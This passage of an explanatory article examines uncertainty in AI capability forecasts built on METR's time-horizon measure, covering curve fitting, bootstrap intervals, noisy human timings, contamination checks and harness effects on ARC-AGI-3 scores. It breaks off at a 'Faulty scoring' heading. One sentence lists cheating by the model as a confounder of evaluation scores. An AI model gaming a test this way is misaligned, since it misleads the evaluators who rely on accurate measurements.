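# Uncertainty in AI forecasts built on limited evaluation evidence

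## What AI forecasts are built from and three ways they can be uncertain

An AI forecast is an estimate of what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by some date, or of how they will affect research, jobs or the economy. Forecasters survey experts, run prediction markets, model the growth of computing power, or extend trends in test results. The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems mostly on software tasks. People have compared its chart of progress since 2019 to Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The version METR used in early 2026 is based on only 228 tasks, and there is even less evidence linking such tests to anything outside them.

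A forecast that extends a trend like this can be uncertain in three ways. The forecaster may have the numbers wrong (parameter uncertainty), the model may have the wrong shape even if the numbers are right (structural uncertainty), or people may do something the forecaster did not allow for, such as cutting investment in half (scenario uncertainty). A range that covers only one of these can look as if it covers all three, so it helps to know where each enters the forecast.

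### From a test result to a decision

An AI forecast starts with an *evaluation*, a test of what an AI system can do, usually a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Analysts then reduce the results to a capability score, one number per system. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into a score with no natural unit. METR expresses its score in human working time. Forecasters plot the scores against the systems' release dates to get a trend, choose a threshold score at which they expect something of interest to happen, and estimate when the trend will reach that score.

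Everything so far concerns test scores. The next step is a claim about a real-world effect, such as that crossing the threshold will speed up research or change how many programmers a company hires, and the step after that is a decision. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments settle in advance which observations should make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI system completing multiweek software projects on its own. They also point out that a forecast is only one input to a decision. A government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and act differently because they weigh security risks against innovation differently.

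The step from test scores to real-world effects is by far the weakest. A test can show fairly directly whether an AI can complete a software task, but a company still has to adopt the system and reorganise work around it. Expert opinion gives some idea of how long that could take. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the machines, was 2116. Both dates may well be far too late, but they come from the same survey and are 69 years apart.

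### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's score, the *50% time horizon*, which is the time that humans typically take to complete the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. A system with a four-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person four hours.

The 228 tasks in the early-2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, fall into 79 families of similar tasks. They range from things a person does in a second to projects that take more than 20 hours. A typical task is to implement a function or train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories). Humans and AI systems get the same instructions, and the same automatic scorer decides whether their results pass.

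Each task needs a *human time*, the time a skilled person takes to do it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data by two statisticians, describes how METR sets this time. Several software engineers, typically about four, make timed attempts at the task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average would be. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate. Human timings are scarcest for the long tasks. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it reported them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

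Each AI system then attempts each task several times, usually eight, because the same system can pass on one run and fail on the next. Every run counts as a pass or a failure. To get from this pile of passes and failures to a horizon, METR (2026), in a March research note on its modelling assumptions, gives the following curve:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

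Here $p$ is the probability that the system passes a task, $t$ is the task's human time, and $h$ is the system's 50% horizon, in the same unit as $t$. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and log is the natural logarithm. The logistic sigmoid $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and $p = \sigma(0) = 1/2$.

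Suppose that a system has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1. The curve then gives it an 80% chance on a 2-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task. With a slope of 0.5 the decline is gentler, and the system reaches 80% only on tasks of half an hour. In general, the task length at which success equals $p$ is

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

so anyone who has $h$ and $\beta$ can read off a horizon for whatever success rate matters to them. The difference can be large. In METR's March fit, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one.

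METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each system, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, so a family of sixteen similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. This keeps the kind of task METR happened to write most often from dominating the score.

The logistic curve is a way of estimating the horizon, not part of its definition. Nguyen and Fithian take a system's average success rate over all tasks of a given human time in a stated population of tasks, and define the horizon as the human time at which that average falls to 50%. Any curve that describes the average well can be used to estimate it. The population of tasks, however, is part of the definition, so the horizon changes with the kind of task even if the AI system stays the same.

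A METR note on the measure's limitations, written by one of the original paper's main authors, reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks. The note also corrects the common misreading that the horizon is how long an AI can work unattended. When these systems solve a task, they are usually much faster than a human. A manager also can't simply hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because the AI would fail half of the tasks at that length, and some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

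### From a trend to a date

Nothing in the curve refers to the calendar. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth in METR's chart is something that the analysts found in the data. The forecast begins when someone assumes that it will continue. If the horizon now is $h$ and it doubles every $D$ months, then after $m$ months it will be $h \cdot 2^{m/D}$. Setting this equal to a threshold $H$ and solving for $m$ gives the crossing date:

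$$\text{date} = \text{now} + D \log_2\left(\frac{H}{h}\right)$$

The logarithm to base 2 counts how many doublings separate the present horizon from the threshold, and $D$ turns that count into months.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest figures. The best public models reach a horizon of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A common threshold is one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. Going from 27 to 167 hours is about a 6.2-fold increase, or 2.6 doublings, which would take about 9.5 months. Counting from the publication date, models would cross the threshold in early September 2027.

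Errors in the formula's inputs affect the forecast date very differently. The present horizon enters through a logarithm, so even a large error in it has a limited effect. If the true horizon is half of 27 hours, the date slips by one doubling time, or 3.6 months. The whole wait, however, is proportional to the doubling time. METR's 2025 paper found a doubling about every seven months over 2019 to 2025. At that pace, the same 2.6 doublings would take a little over 18 months, until about June 2028. The further away the threshold, the more the doubling time matters compared with the present horizon.

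The choice of a 50% success rate also affects the forecast date. Suppose a user needs 80% reliability, and the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6. If that ratio stays fixed, the 80% horizon needs 3.3 more doublings than the 50% horizon to reach a working month, which adds about a year. Two people who agree on every measurement can therefore give dates about a year apart if they require different success rates before saying that a model "can do" a task.

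### Parameter, structural and scenario uncertainty

*Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about the values of the numbers in a model, given the model's form. The September 2027 date depends on two estimates that could be wrong, a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR's error bars on a single system's horizon have often spanned a factor of two in each direction, which by the formula shifts the date by one doubling time either way. The doubling time looks steadier. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reworked the human times in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would shift the working-month forecast by about one month.

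*Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether the model has the right form, including what its inputs measure. The horizon may not keep doubling at a constant pace until it reaches 167 hours, and a system that got there may not be able to do a month of someone's job. Estimating the 27 and the 3.6 more precisely would not resolve either uncertainty. According to the METR note on limitations, all of the organisation's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. A 167-hour horizon on solitary tasks may therefore not translate into the ability to do month-long projects with colleagues, and the crossing-date formula has no term for this difference.

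*Scenario uncertainty* concerns future choices and conditions that the model takes as inputs. Here, it includes whether AI companies will keep up their spending through September 2027 and whether governments will let them. The 3.6-month doubling time resulted from the investment, chip supply and regulation of the period that METR measured, so extending it assumes that all three will continue as before.

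The vocabulary is older than AI forecasting. In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995), the statistician David Draper divided a statistical model into structural assumptions, such as the shape of a curve, and parameters, which have meaning only within a particular structure. He argued that analysts tend to search the data for one best structure and then proceed as if they knew it to be true, so their ranges are too narrow. One of his examples was a set of oil price forecasts from the early 1980s, for which experts ran ten economic models under a dozen scenarios for inputs such as demand growth. By 1986 the actual price was far below their projections. Because the forecasts covered several models and several scenarios, Draper could ask how much of the uncertainty came from each.

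Climate scientists routinely divide the uncertainty in their projections by source. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (2009), Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton took temperature projections from fifteen climate models under three scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. They divided the spread into disagreement between models, differences between emissions scenarios, and natural variability, which is the fluctuation that would occur even if emissions did not change. Model disagreement and natural variability accounted for most of the spread in projections a decade or two ahead, while the choice of emissions scenario mattered more towards the end of the century. The comparison with AI forecasting is loose because each climate model has its own parameter values, so much of what an AI forecaster would call parameter uncertainty is counted as disagreement between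 models. But an emissions scenario plays the same role as a scenario for AI investment, because it represents people's decisions, which physics cannot predict.

### What the split is for

Parameter uncertainty shrinks with more data of the same kind. When METR enlarged its suite from about 170 tasks to 228, the upper end of its uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. More data does not reduce structural uncertainty in this way, because extra tasks only make the estimate of the chosen curve more precise, whether or not it is the right curve. Fitting a different model to the same data can expose structural uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian did this with METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises as the time humans need goes from 2 to 30 minutes, a pattern the standard curve cannot show.

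Neither remedy helps much with scenario uncertainty, so an honest forecast should be conditional, giving a date that holds if investment continues at a stated rate. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts in this form because they are more useful for judging policies. An official who is told that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance, but can find out by comparing a forecast that assumes the policy with one that doesn't.

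*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) shows all three kinds of uncertainty. This forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when AI companies will have a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. One simple extrapolation gave July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allowed for parameter uncertainty. The other simple models gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028, and a more elaborate model, which the group filtered to match recent evidence of acceleration, had a median of February 2027. Switching models therefore moved the central date by more than a year, while allowing for parameter uncertainty within one model moved it by two months. The two-month shift is only in the central estimate and does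 not measure how wide the parameter uncertainty is.

The forecast's scenario assumption, stated in a parenthesis, is "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Lifland and colleagues argue in the same post that a pause or slowdown is urgent, so their date describes a world they are trying to prevent. A reader who accepts all of their modelling but thinks a slowdown is likely should expect a later date.

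### Where the borders blur

How much uncertainty falls under each heading depends partly on how the forecaster writes the model down. METR's March note gives a small example. The standard method gives every AI system its own slope $\beta$. An alternative is to penalise slopes for straying from their average, and METR found that predictions on tasks left out of the fit kept improving as the penalty grew. In the limit of a very large penalty, all systems share one slope. Varying a single parameter, the strength of the penalty, therefore answered what sounds like a question about structure, namely whether each system has its own slope.

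The growth of the horizon allows the same move, with larger consequences. Instead of arguing over whether growth is exponential, a forecaster can let each doubling take $g$ times as long as the one before. With $n$ doublings to go and the first of them lasting $D$ months, the wait is then

$$D \cdot \frac{1 - g^{\,n}}{1 - g}$$

As $g$ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary formula. If $g$ is 0.9, the horizon reaches a working month only slightly sooner, after 8.7 months instead of 9.5. But the waits now add up to a finite total, and the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. The AI Futures Project's model has such a parameter. According to the METR note on limitations, changing it can move the arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. (An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep for coding even if that meant losing all its human software engineers.) This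 is formally parameter uncertainty, since it concerns the value of one number, but it amounts to the earlier structural question about the shape of the trend, on which the data provide little evidence.

Forecasters can also turn scenarios into probabilities. Assigning a 30% probability to a year-long pause, for example, treats a political choice as one more number to draw at random. This makes it easier to produce a single overall range, but it hides from a government that its own decisions partly determine that probability.

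## Parameter uncertainty from few tasks and noisy human times

By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon METR had measured. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, puts it at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because the suite has few very long tasks and partly because METR had to guess the human times for those tasks more often than for shorter ones. The interval reflects only the shortage of tasks, because METR's method treats the human times as exact.

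### How METR resamples its tasks

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. METR can't repeat its study with hundreds of fresh task suites, so it uses a *bootstrap*. It lets the tasks it has stand in for the population they came from, and draws new suites from them at random. METR's March note describes the draw as hierarchical, with three levels:

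1. Draw as many task families as the suite contains, with replacement, so that some families appear several times and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw from the AI system's attempts with replacement.

METR then recomputes the family weights, refits the curve and records the horizon. The interval is the middle 95% of the horizons recorded over many repetitions. An average draw contains only about 50 different families out of the 79, so the spread of the results shows how much a horizon depends on which families METR happened to write. In its January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that the whole analysis takes something like 300,000 curve fits, most of them for these intervals.

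The sampling levels matter because models tend to succeed or fail on similar tasks together. If METR drew individual attempts from one pool, almost every task would appear in every sample, and the intervals would be much too narrow.

The intervals below come from METR's January release of the 228-task suite, except for the last, which is the one Cotra gives.

| AI system | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Horizon ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ horizon |
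|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

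Most of these intervals span about a factor of two in each direction. They describe how much a horizon might change if METR wrote a new suite of the same kind. Rerunning the same system on the same tasks would change it much less. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because all the systems face the same tasks and so share much of the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

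### Why repeated runs add little

With 228 tasks and eight runs each, METR has about 1,800 passes and failures per system, but later runs on a task mostly repeat the result of the first. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data, the system passed every time or failed every time. If runs were independent given the fitted curve, this would be true of only about 60% of sets. Even that figure is as high as 60% because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given system.

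A standard formula for clustered data gives the cost of this repetition. Suppose that a system attempts $n$ tasks $m$ times each and passes a share $p$ of all runs. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two runs on the same task. It is 0 if runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 if every task is always a pass or always a failure. Each run has variance $p(1-p)$ and shares a covariance of $\rho\,p(1-p)$ with each of the other $m-1$ runs on its task. Adding these up and averaging over the tasks gives the standard error of the success rate:

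$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

If an evaluation has 30 tasks with 8 runs each, a 50% success rate and a correlation of 0.8 between runs of the same task, its 240 runs are equivalent to 240/6.6, or about 36, independent runs. The standard error is then 0.083. Treating all 240 runs as independent would give 0.032 and an interval less than half as wide as it should be. One run per task would give 0.091, and no number of extra runs on the same tasks would raise the effective sample above 30/0.8 = 37.5. Running 60 tasks once each would give 0.065 with a quarter of the runs.

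The correlation of 0.8 is illustrative, and an analyst doesn't need to know the actual value to get the right standard error. When every task has the same number of runs, the analyst can calculate each task's success rate and treat the 30 rates as the data. This gives a *clustered standard error*. The same reasoning applies when each cluster is a family of similar tasks.

An error in the success rate becomes a larger error in the horizon when the curve is shallow. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope $\beta$ of about 0.6. At that slope, if all 30 tasks in the example were about as long as the horizon, a 95% interval on the success rate would give a horizon interval extending a factor of about 3 above and below the estimate. The mistaken standard error would give a factor of only 1.5. METR's real intervals are usually narrower than a factor of 3 because the other tasks in the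 suite also help determine the curve.

### Too few tasks at the top

To estimate a system's time horizon, METR needs both tasks that the system can do and tasks that it can't. The newsletter Understanding AI attributes the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 to a shortage of tasks that it can't do, since the model solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. Cotra counted 19 tasks with estimated human times above eight hours, of which the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. If a bootstrap draw leaves out most of the failures, the fitted curve shows little decline in success on long tasks, and the horizon estimate comes out high. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the interval's upper end of 66 hours is an extrapolation.

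A handful of tasks can also move the central estimate. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR dropped the public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to a little over 7. For most other systems, the horizon changed by no more than 10%. METR traced almost all of the drop to the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is noise from a small sample.

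Measuring horizons at high success rates requires far more tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. That number is plausible because a system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row. With fewer tasks, even a perfect record could not rule out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence.

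The standard error formula also fails for very small samples. If a system passes four tasks out of four, $p(1-p)$ and the standard error are both zero, as if it were certain to pass a fifth. A Bayesian analysis avoids this by starting from a prior, a distribution of beliefs held before seeing the data. If the prior treats all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, four passes out of four give a 95% *credible interval* from 48% to 99.5%. Given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in that range. Many people mistakenly interpret a confidence interval this way. With only four data points, a different prior can noticeably change the credible interval.

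Hierarchical models extend this idea to a whole suite. They give each family its own typical difficulty, let each task deviate from it, and estimate the size of the deviations from the data. One of Nguyen and Fithian's models is hierarchical, although they fit it by maximum likelihood rather than with priors on every parameter. It replaces METR's square-root weights with an estimated family effect and includes a correlation between runs, so that extra runs on the same task count for less. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fits a fully Bayesian model of task difficulty and AI ability. Moss's intervals, like METR's, are still too narrow because both analyses treat the human times as known.

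### Noise in the human times

People vary a lot in how long they take to do the same task. To measure this, METR assumed that each successful attempt takes the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and estimated the size of that factor from tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true length. Averaging narrows this range. Under METR's noise estimate, the geometric mean of four successful attempts has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.65 of the true length.

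Expert estimates are noisier, with 80% within a factor of 4 of the true length. METR could check this only on tasks that someone completed after the expert had estimated their length. Some tasks have no timings because everyone who tried them failed, and experts may well estimate those less accurately.

Errors in the recorded task times cancel only partly across the 228 tasks. Suppose that two tasks each actually take eight hours, but METR recorded one as 20 hours and the other as three. A system that solves the first gets credit for a 20-hour task, and if it fails the second, it is marked as failing a three-hour one. Both errors make success look less dependent on task length than it is, so the fitted curve is too shallow and the 80% horizon too low. The tasks with the longest recorded times are also disproportionately those whose times METR overestimated, which inflates the 50% horizons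 of the strongest systems.

METR can't remove the noise to see what the horizons would be without it, but it can add more. That is the idea behind *simulate and extrapolate* (SIMEX), a method for correcting measurement error. METR multiplied the recorded times by extra random noise, with a variance equal to $\lambda$ times its estimate of the noise already there. It created 200 noisy datasets for each value of $\lambda$, refitted the horizons and looked at how they changed. It then fitted the relationship

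$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)} = e^{c\lambda}$$

where $h(0)$ is the horizon from the original data and $c$ measures how strongly noise inflates it. Setting $\lambda = -1$ takes away as much noise as the data are thought to contain, and multiplies the horizon by $e^{-c}$.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowers the 50% horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raises the 80% horizon by 9%. These estimates are uncertain, partly because the correction extrapolates in a direction where there are no data. When METR added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the 95% range of effects on the 50% horizon ran from no change to an increase of 150%. METR concludes that accounting for the noise could reduce the model's 50% horizon by 25 to 40% on average under its standard curve, but it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

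In a cruder check, METR capped all human times at eight hours, reasoning that several tasks probably do take at least that long. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by a smaller amount, 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated task times can't fully explain the long horizons.

In January, METR wrote that adding independent noise to the human times made little difference to its results. The March findings are consistent with this for the overall trend, since the correction hardly changes any 50% horizon for models before Claude Opus 4.5. The correction does matter for the newest systems, which are near the top of the suite and are the ones people quote.

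ErnestScribbler's November reanalysis addressed the same problem by carrying the uncertainty in each task's human time through to the horizons and doubling times. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Applied on a logarithmic scale, that increase would stretch Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 170–729 minutes to roughly 155–820 minutes. The change is modest because independent errors largely average out and the choice of tasks already contributes so much uncertainty. Errors that all the human times share would not average out, and they can be much larger.

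### Who gets timed, and which attempts count

METR's human times come only from people who succeeded. Suppose three people finish a task in two, three and four hours, and a fourth gives up after six. The geometric mean of the successful attempts is 2.9 hours. If the fourth person would have needed at least six hours, the geometric mean for all four is at least 3.5 hours, or 20% more. Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for studies that end before every patient has died, can use the unfinished attempt as a lower bound on that person's time.

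METR left out the failures because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with task length. That is a fair objection to treating every failure as a sign of a long task, but dropping them all skews the sample towards fast completions. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that moves the forecast date for reaching a threshold 1.3 to 2 months earlier. The noise correction instead lowers the current horizon by 25 to 40%, which moves the date 1.5 to 2.7 months later if the doubling time stays the same. The two corrections could roughly offset each other for the newest systems, though nobody has estimated them jointly.

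Other conventions matter about as much. According to METR's January note, using the arithmetic mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would make the human times about 25% longer. METR timed skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The note says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Timing only top engineers would shorten the human times and therefore the horizons, even though the AI systems' abilities would be the same.

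### An error shared by all models

Suppose that every recorded human time is too long by the same factor $k$. In METR's curve, a system's chance of success depends only on $\log h - \log t$, the difference between the logarithms of its horizon and the task's length. Multiplying every $t$ by $k$ leaves the fit unchanged if $h$ is multiplied by $k$ as well. Every measured horizon $\hat h_i$ is therefore $k$ times the true one, and

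$$\log_2 \hat h_i = \log_2 h_i + \log_2 k$$

On METR's logarithmic chart, all the points move up by the same distance, so a straight line fitted through them also moves up but keeps its slope. The doubling time $D$ is one over that slope, so it doesn't change.

The crossing date does change. The measured data put the crossing of a threshold $H$ at $D\log_2(H/kh)$ months from now, while the true wait is $D\log_2(H/h)$. The difference is

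$$\Delta = D \log_2 k$$

The true crossing comes later than the forecast by this amount if the human times are too long, and earlier by the same amount if they are too short by the same factor. The shift is the same for near and distant thresholds. It arises because the threshold is a fixed number of hours, so a forecast of when horizons will be ten times today's would not be affected.

ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's noise model implies a similar spread, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 2.2. With $k = 2.3$, the crossing moves by 4.8 months if the doubling time is 4 months, and by 4.3 months if it is the more recent 3.6 months.

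The doubling time is also uncertain. In its January release, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval from 107 to 161 days. Applying the same relative error to 3.6 months gives a range from 2.9 to 4.4 months. Going from 27 hours to a working month takes 2.6 doublings, so the wait could be anywhere from 7.7 to 11.6 months. That error is smaller than the 4.3 months in either direction from a shared factor of 2.3. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the uncertainty in the doubling time matters about as much as the shared factor, and beyond that it has the larger effect.

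If the errors in METR's horizon estimates are shared across models, a forecaster can trust the trend more than any single horizon on it. But changing the task suite showed that the errors can differ between models. On the enlarged suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

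An error in human times that depends on task length would also change the slope. The effect is likely to be small over METR's full history, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the recorded times were correct for the shortest tasks and rose gradually to twice the true value for the longest, the doubling time would be off by only about 8%. The same error matters much more over a short period. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is only 3.6 doublings above that of Claude Sonnet 3.7, released about a year earlier. If one of those doublings came from overestimated human times, the true doubling time over that year would be almost 40% longer than the measured one.

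Tom Cunningham, also at METR, has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings. The error would run the other way if METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger engineers, since the recorded times would then be too short and progress would be faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times move by less than 10% does not cover this possibility. Testing it requires data on who attempted each task, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

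## Confounded evaluations and errors that more data does not remove

Adding tasks to an evaluation shrinks only part of the error in a capability score. Suppose that $n$ independent tasks serve to estimate a system's true success rate, and that something about the test pushes the results up or down on average. The estimate then equals the true rate plus a bias plus random noise. Because the noise averages out to zero, the expected squared error has just two parts:

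$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result. The number of tasks appears only in the second part.

Suppose a system can solve half of all tasks of some kind, but leaked answers raise its pass rate to 60%. With 30 tasks, the typical error (the square root of the MSE) is 13 percentage points, and the 95% interval of roughly 42% to 78% still contains the true 50%. With 300 tasks, the typical error is still 10 points, but the interval narrows to between 54% and 66% and excludes the true 50%, so the evaluator becomes more confident in a wrong estimate.

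A measurement is *confounded* when something other than the quantity it is meant to measure distorts it. Capability scores have at least five common confounders: exposure to the test material, the test setup, faulty scoring, cheating by the model, and the choice of tasks. These belong under structural uncertainty because they affect what a forecast's inputs measure.

### Exposure to test material

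A model trained on data that included a task or its answer may pass that task by recall. To check for this, evaluators can drop the public tasks and see whether the score falls. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a drop of 0.7 doublings, or between two and three months of progress at the current pace.

METR had reasons besides Anthropic's denial not to attribute this to contamination. Simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised anything about RE-Bench, the source of nearly all of the drop. RE-Bench problems involve optimising code, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on that kind of problem in other tests. On four of the five RE-Bench problems, it passed 86% to 100% of its runs, whereas its predecessor, Opus 4.5, passed between none and half. Either leaked answers or a real gain in skill would produce this pattern.

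An evaluator can't separate the two explanations with this suite. All five RE-Bench problems are public, compared with only 1 of the 66 very short tasks and 28 of the 157 tasks in HCAST, which supplies most of the longer tasks. Removing the public tasks therefore removes a whole type of task, optimisation problems, along with the effect of any leak. To tell which of the two mattered, they would need new, private optimisation problems.

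Removing the public tasks hardly changed the 50% horizons of most other systems, which is evidence against widespread memorisation. It changed their 80% horizons more, and many recent models did somewhat worse. The effect of removing these tasks also compounds with other analysis choices. Applying METR's correction for noisy human times to the private tasks alone gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which is less than half the headline figure and at the bottom of that figure's 95% interval.

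In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin suspects a much larger problem. He matched 35 of the HCAST task families in METR's original 2025 suite to the contamination risks that HCAST's creators had assigned them. Eleven families had solutions online, and in another ten the tasks were public. He argues that exposure on this scale would inflate some results and not others, so it could change the shape of the trend as well as raise it. His count shows how much a model could have memorised but not whether any model did, and METR's private-task results suggest that the effect on most 50% horizons is small.

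### Test setup and spending on computation

Evaluators run a model inside a *harness*, software that controls which tools the model can use and what it remembers from one step to the next. The harness can matter more than the difference between two generations of models. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize foundation, puts AI systems into unfamiliar grid games without telling them the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's results page lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from a run that used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness, the score was 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

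ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller breakdown for the previous version of the model. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

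| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Adapted harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The score depends heavily on the effort setting in the standard harness but hardly at all in the adapted one. Spending more doesn't raise the score here, since the best results in the standard harness were also the cheapest. A single published score for the same model on the same games could have been anything from 17.5% to 99.9%.

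OpenAI had traced the cause in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of the later model show an effect at least as large.

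ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the adapted one to find out what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. A trend that mixes scores from the two can be misleading. ARC Prize's results page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, measured with the standard harness, and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, measured with the adapted one. That is a gain of 92 points in under two months. With the standard harness for both, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large.

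According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff instead choose a harness for each new model using a small set of practice tasks. They fix failures unrelated to ability and afterwards check that the model had a large enough token budget (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes). This makes METR less likely to underrate a model, but it also means that part of the measured difference between two models may come from how well the staff adapted the setup to each.

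### Faulty scoring

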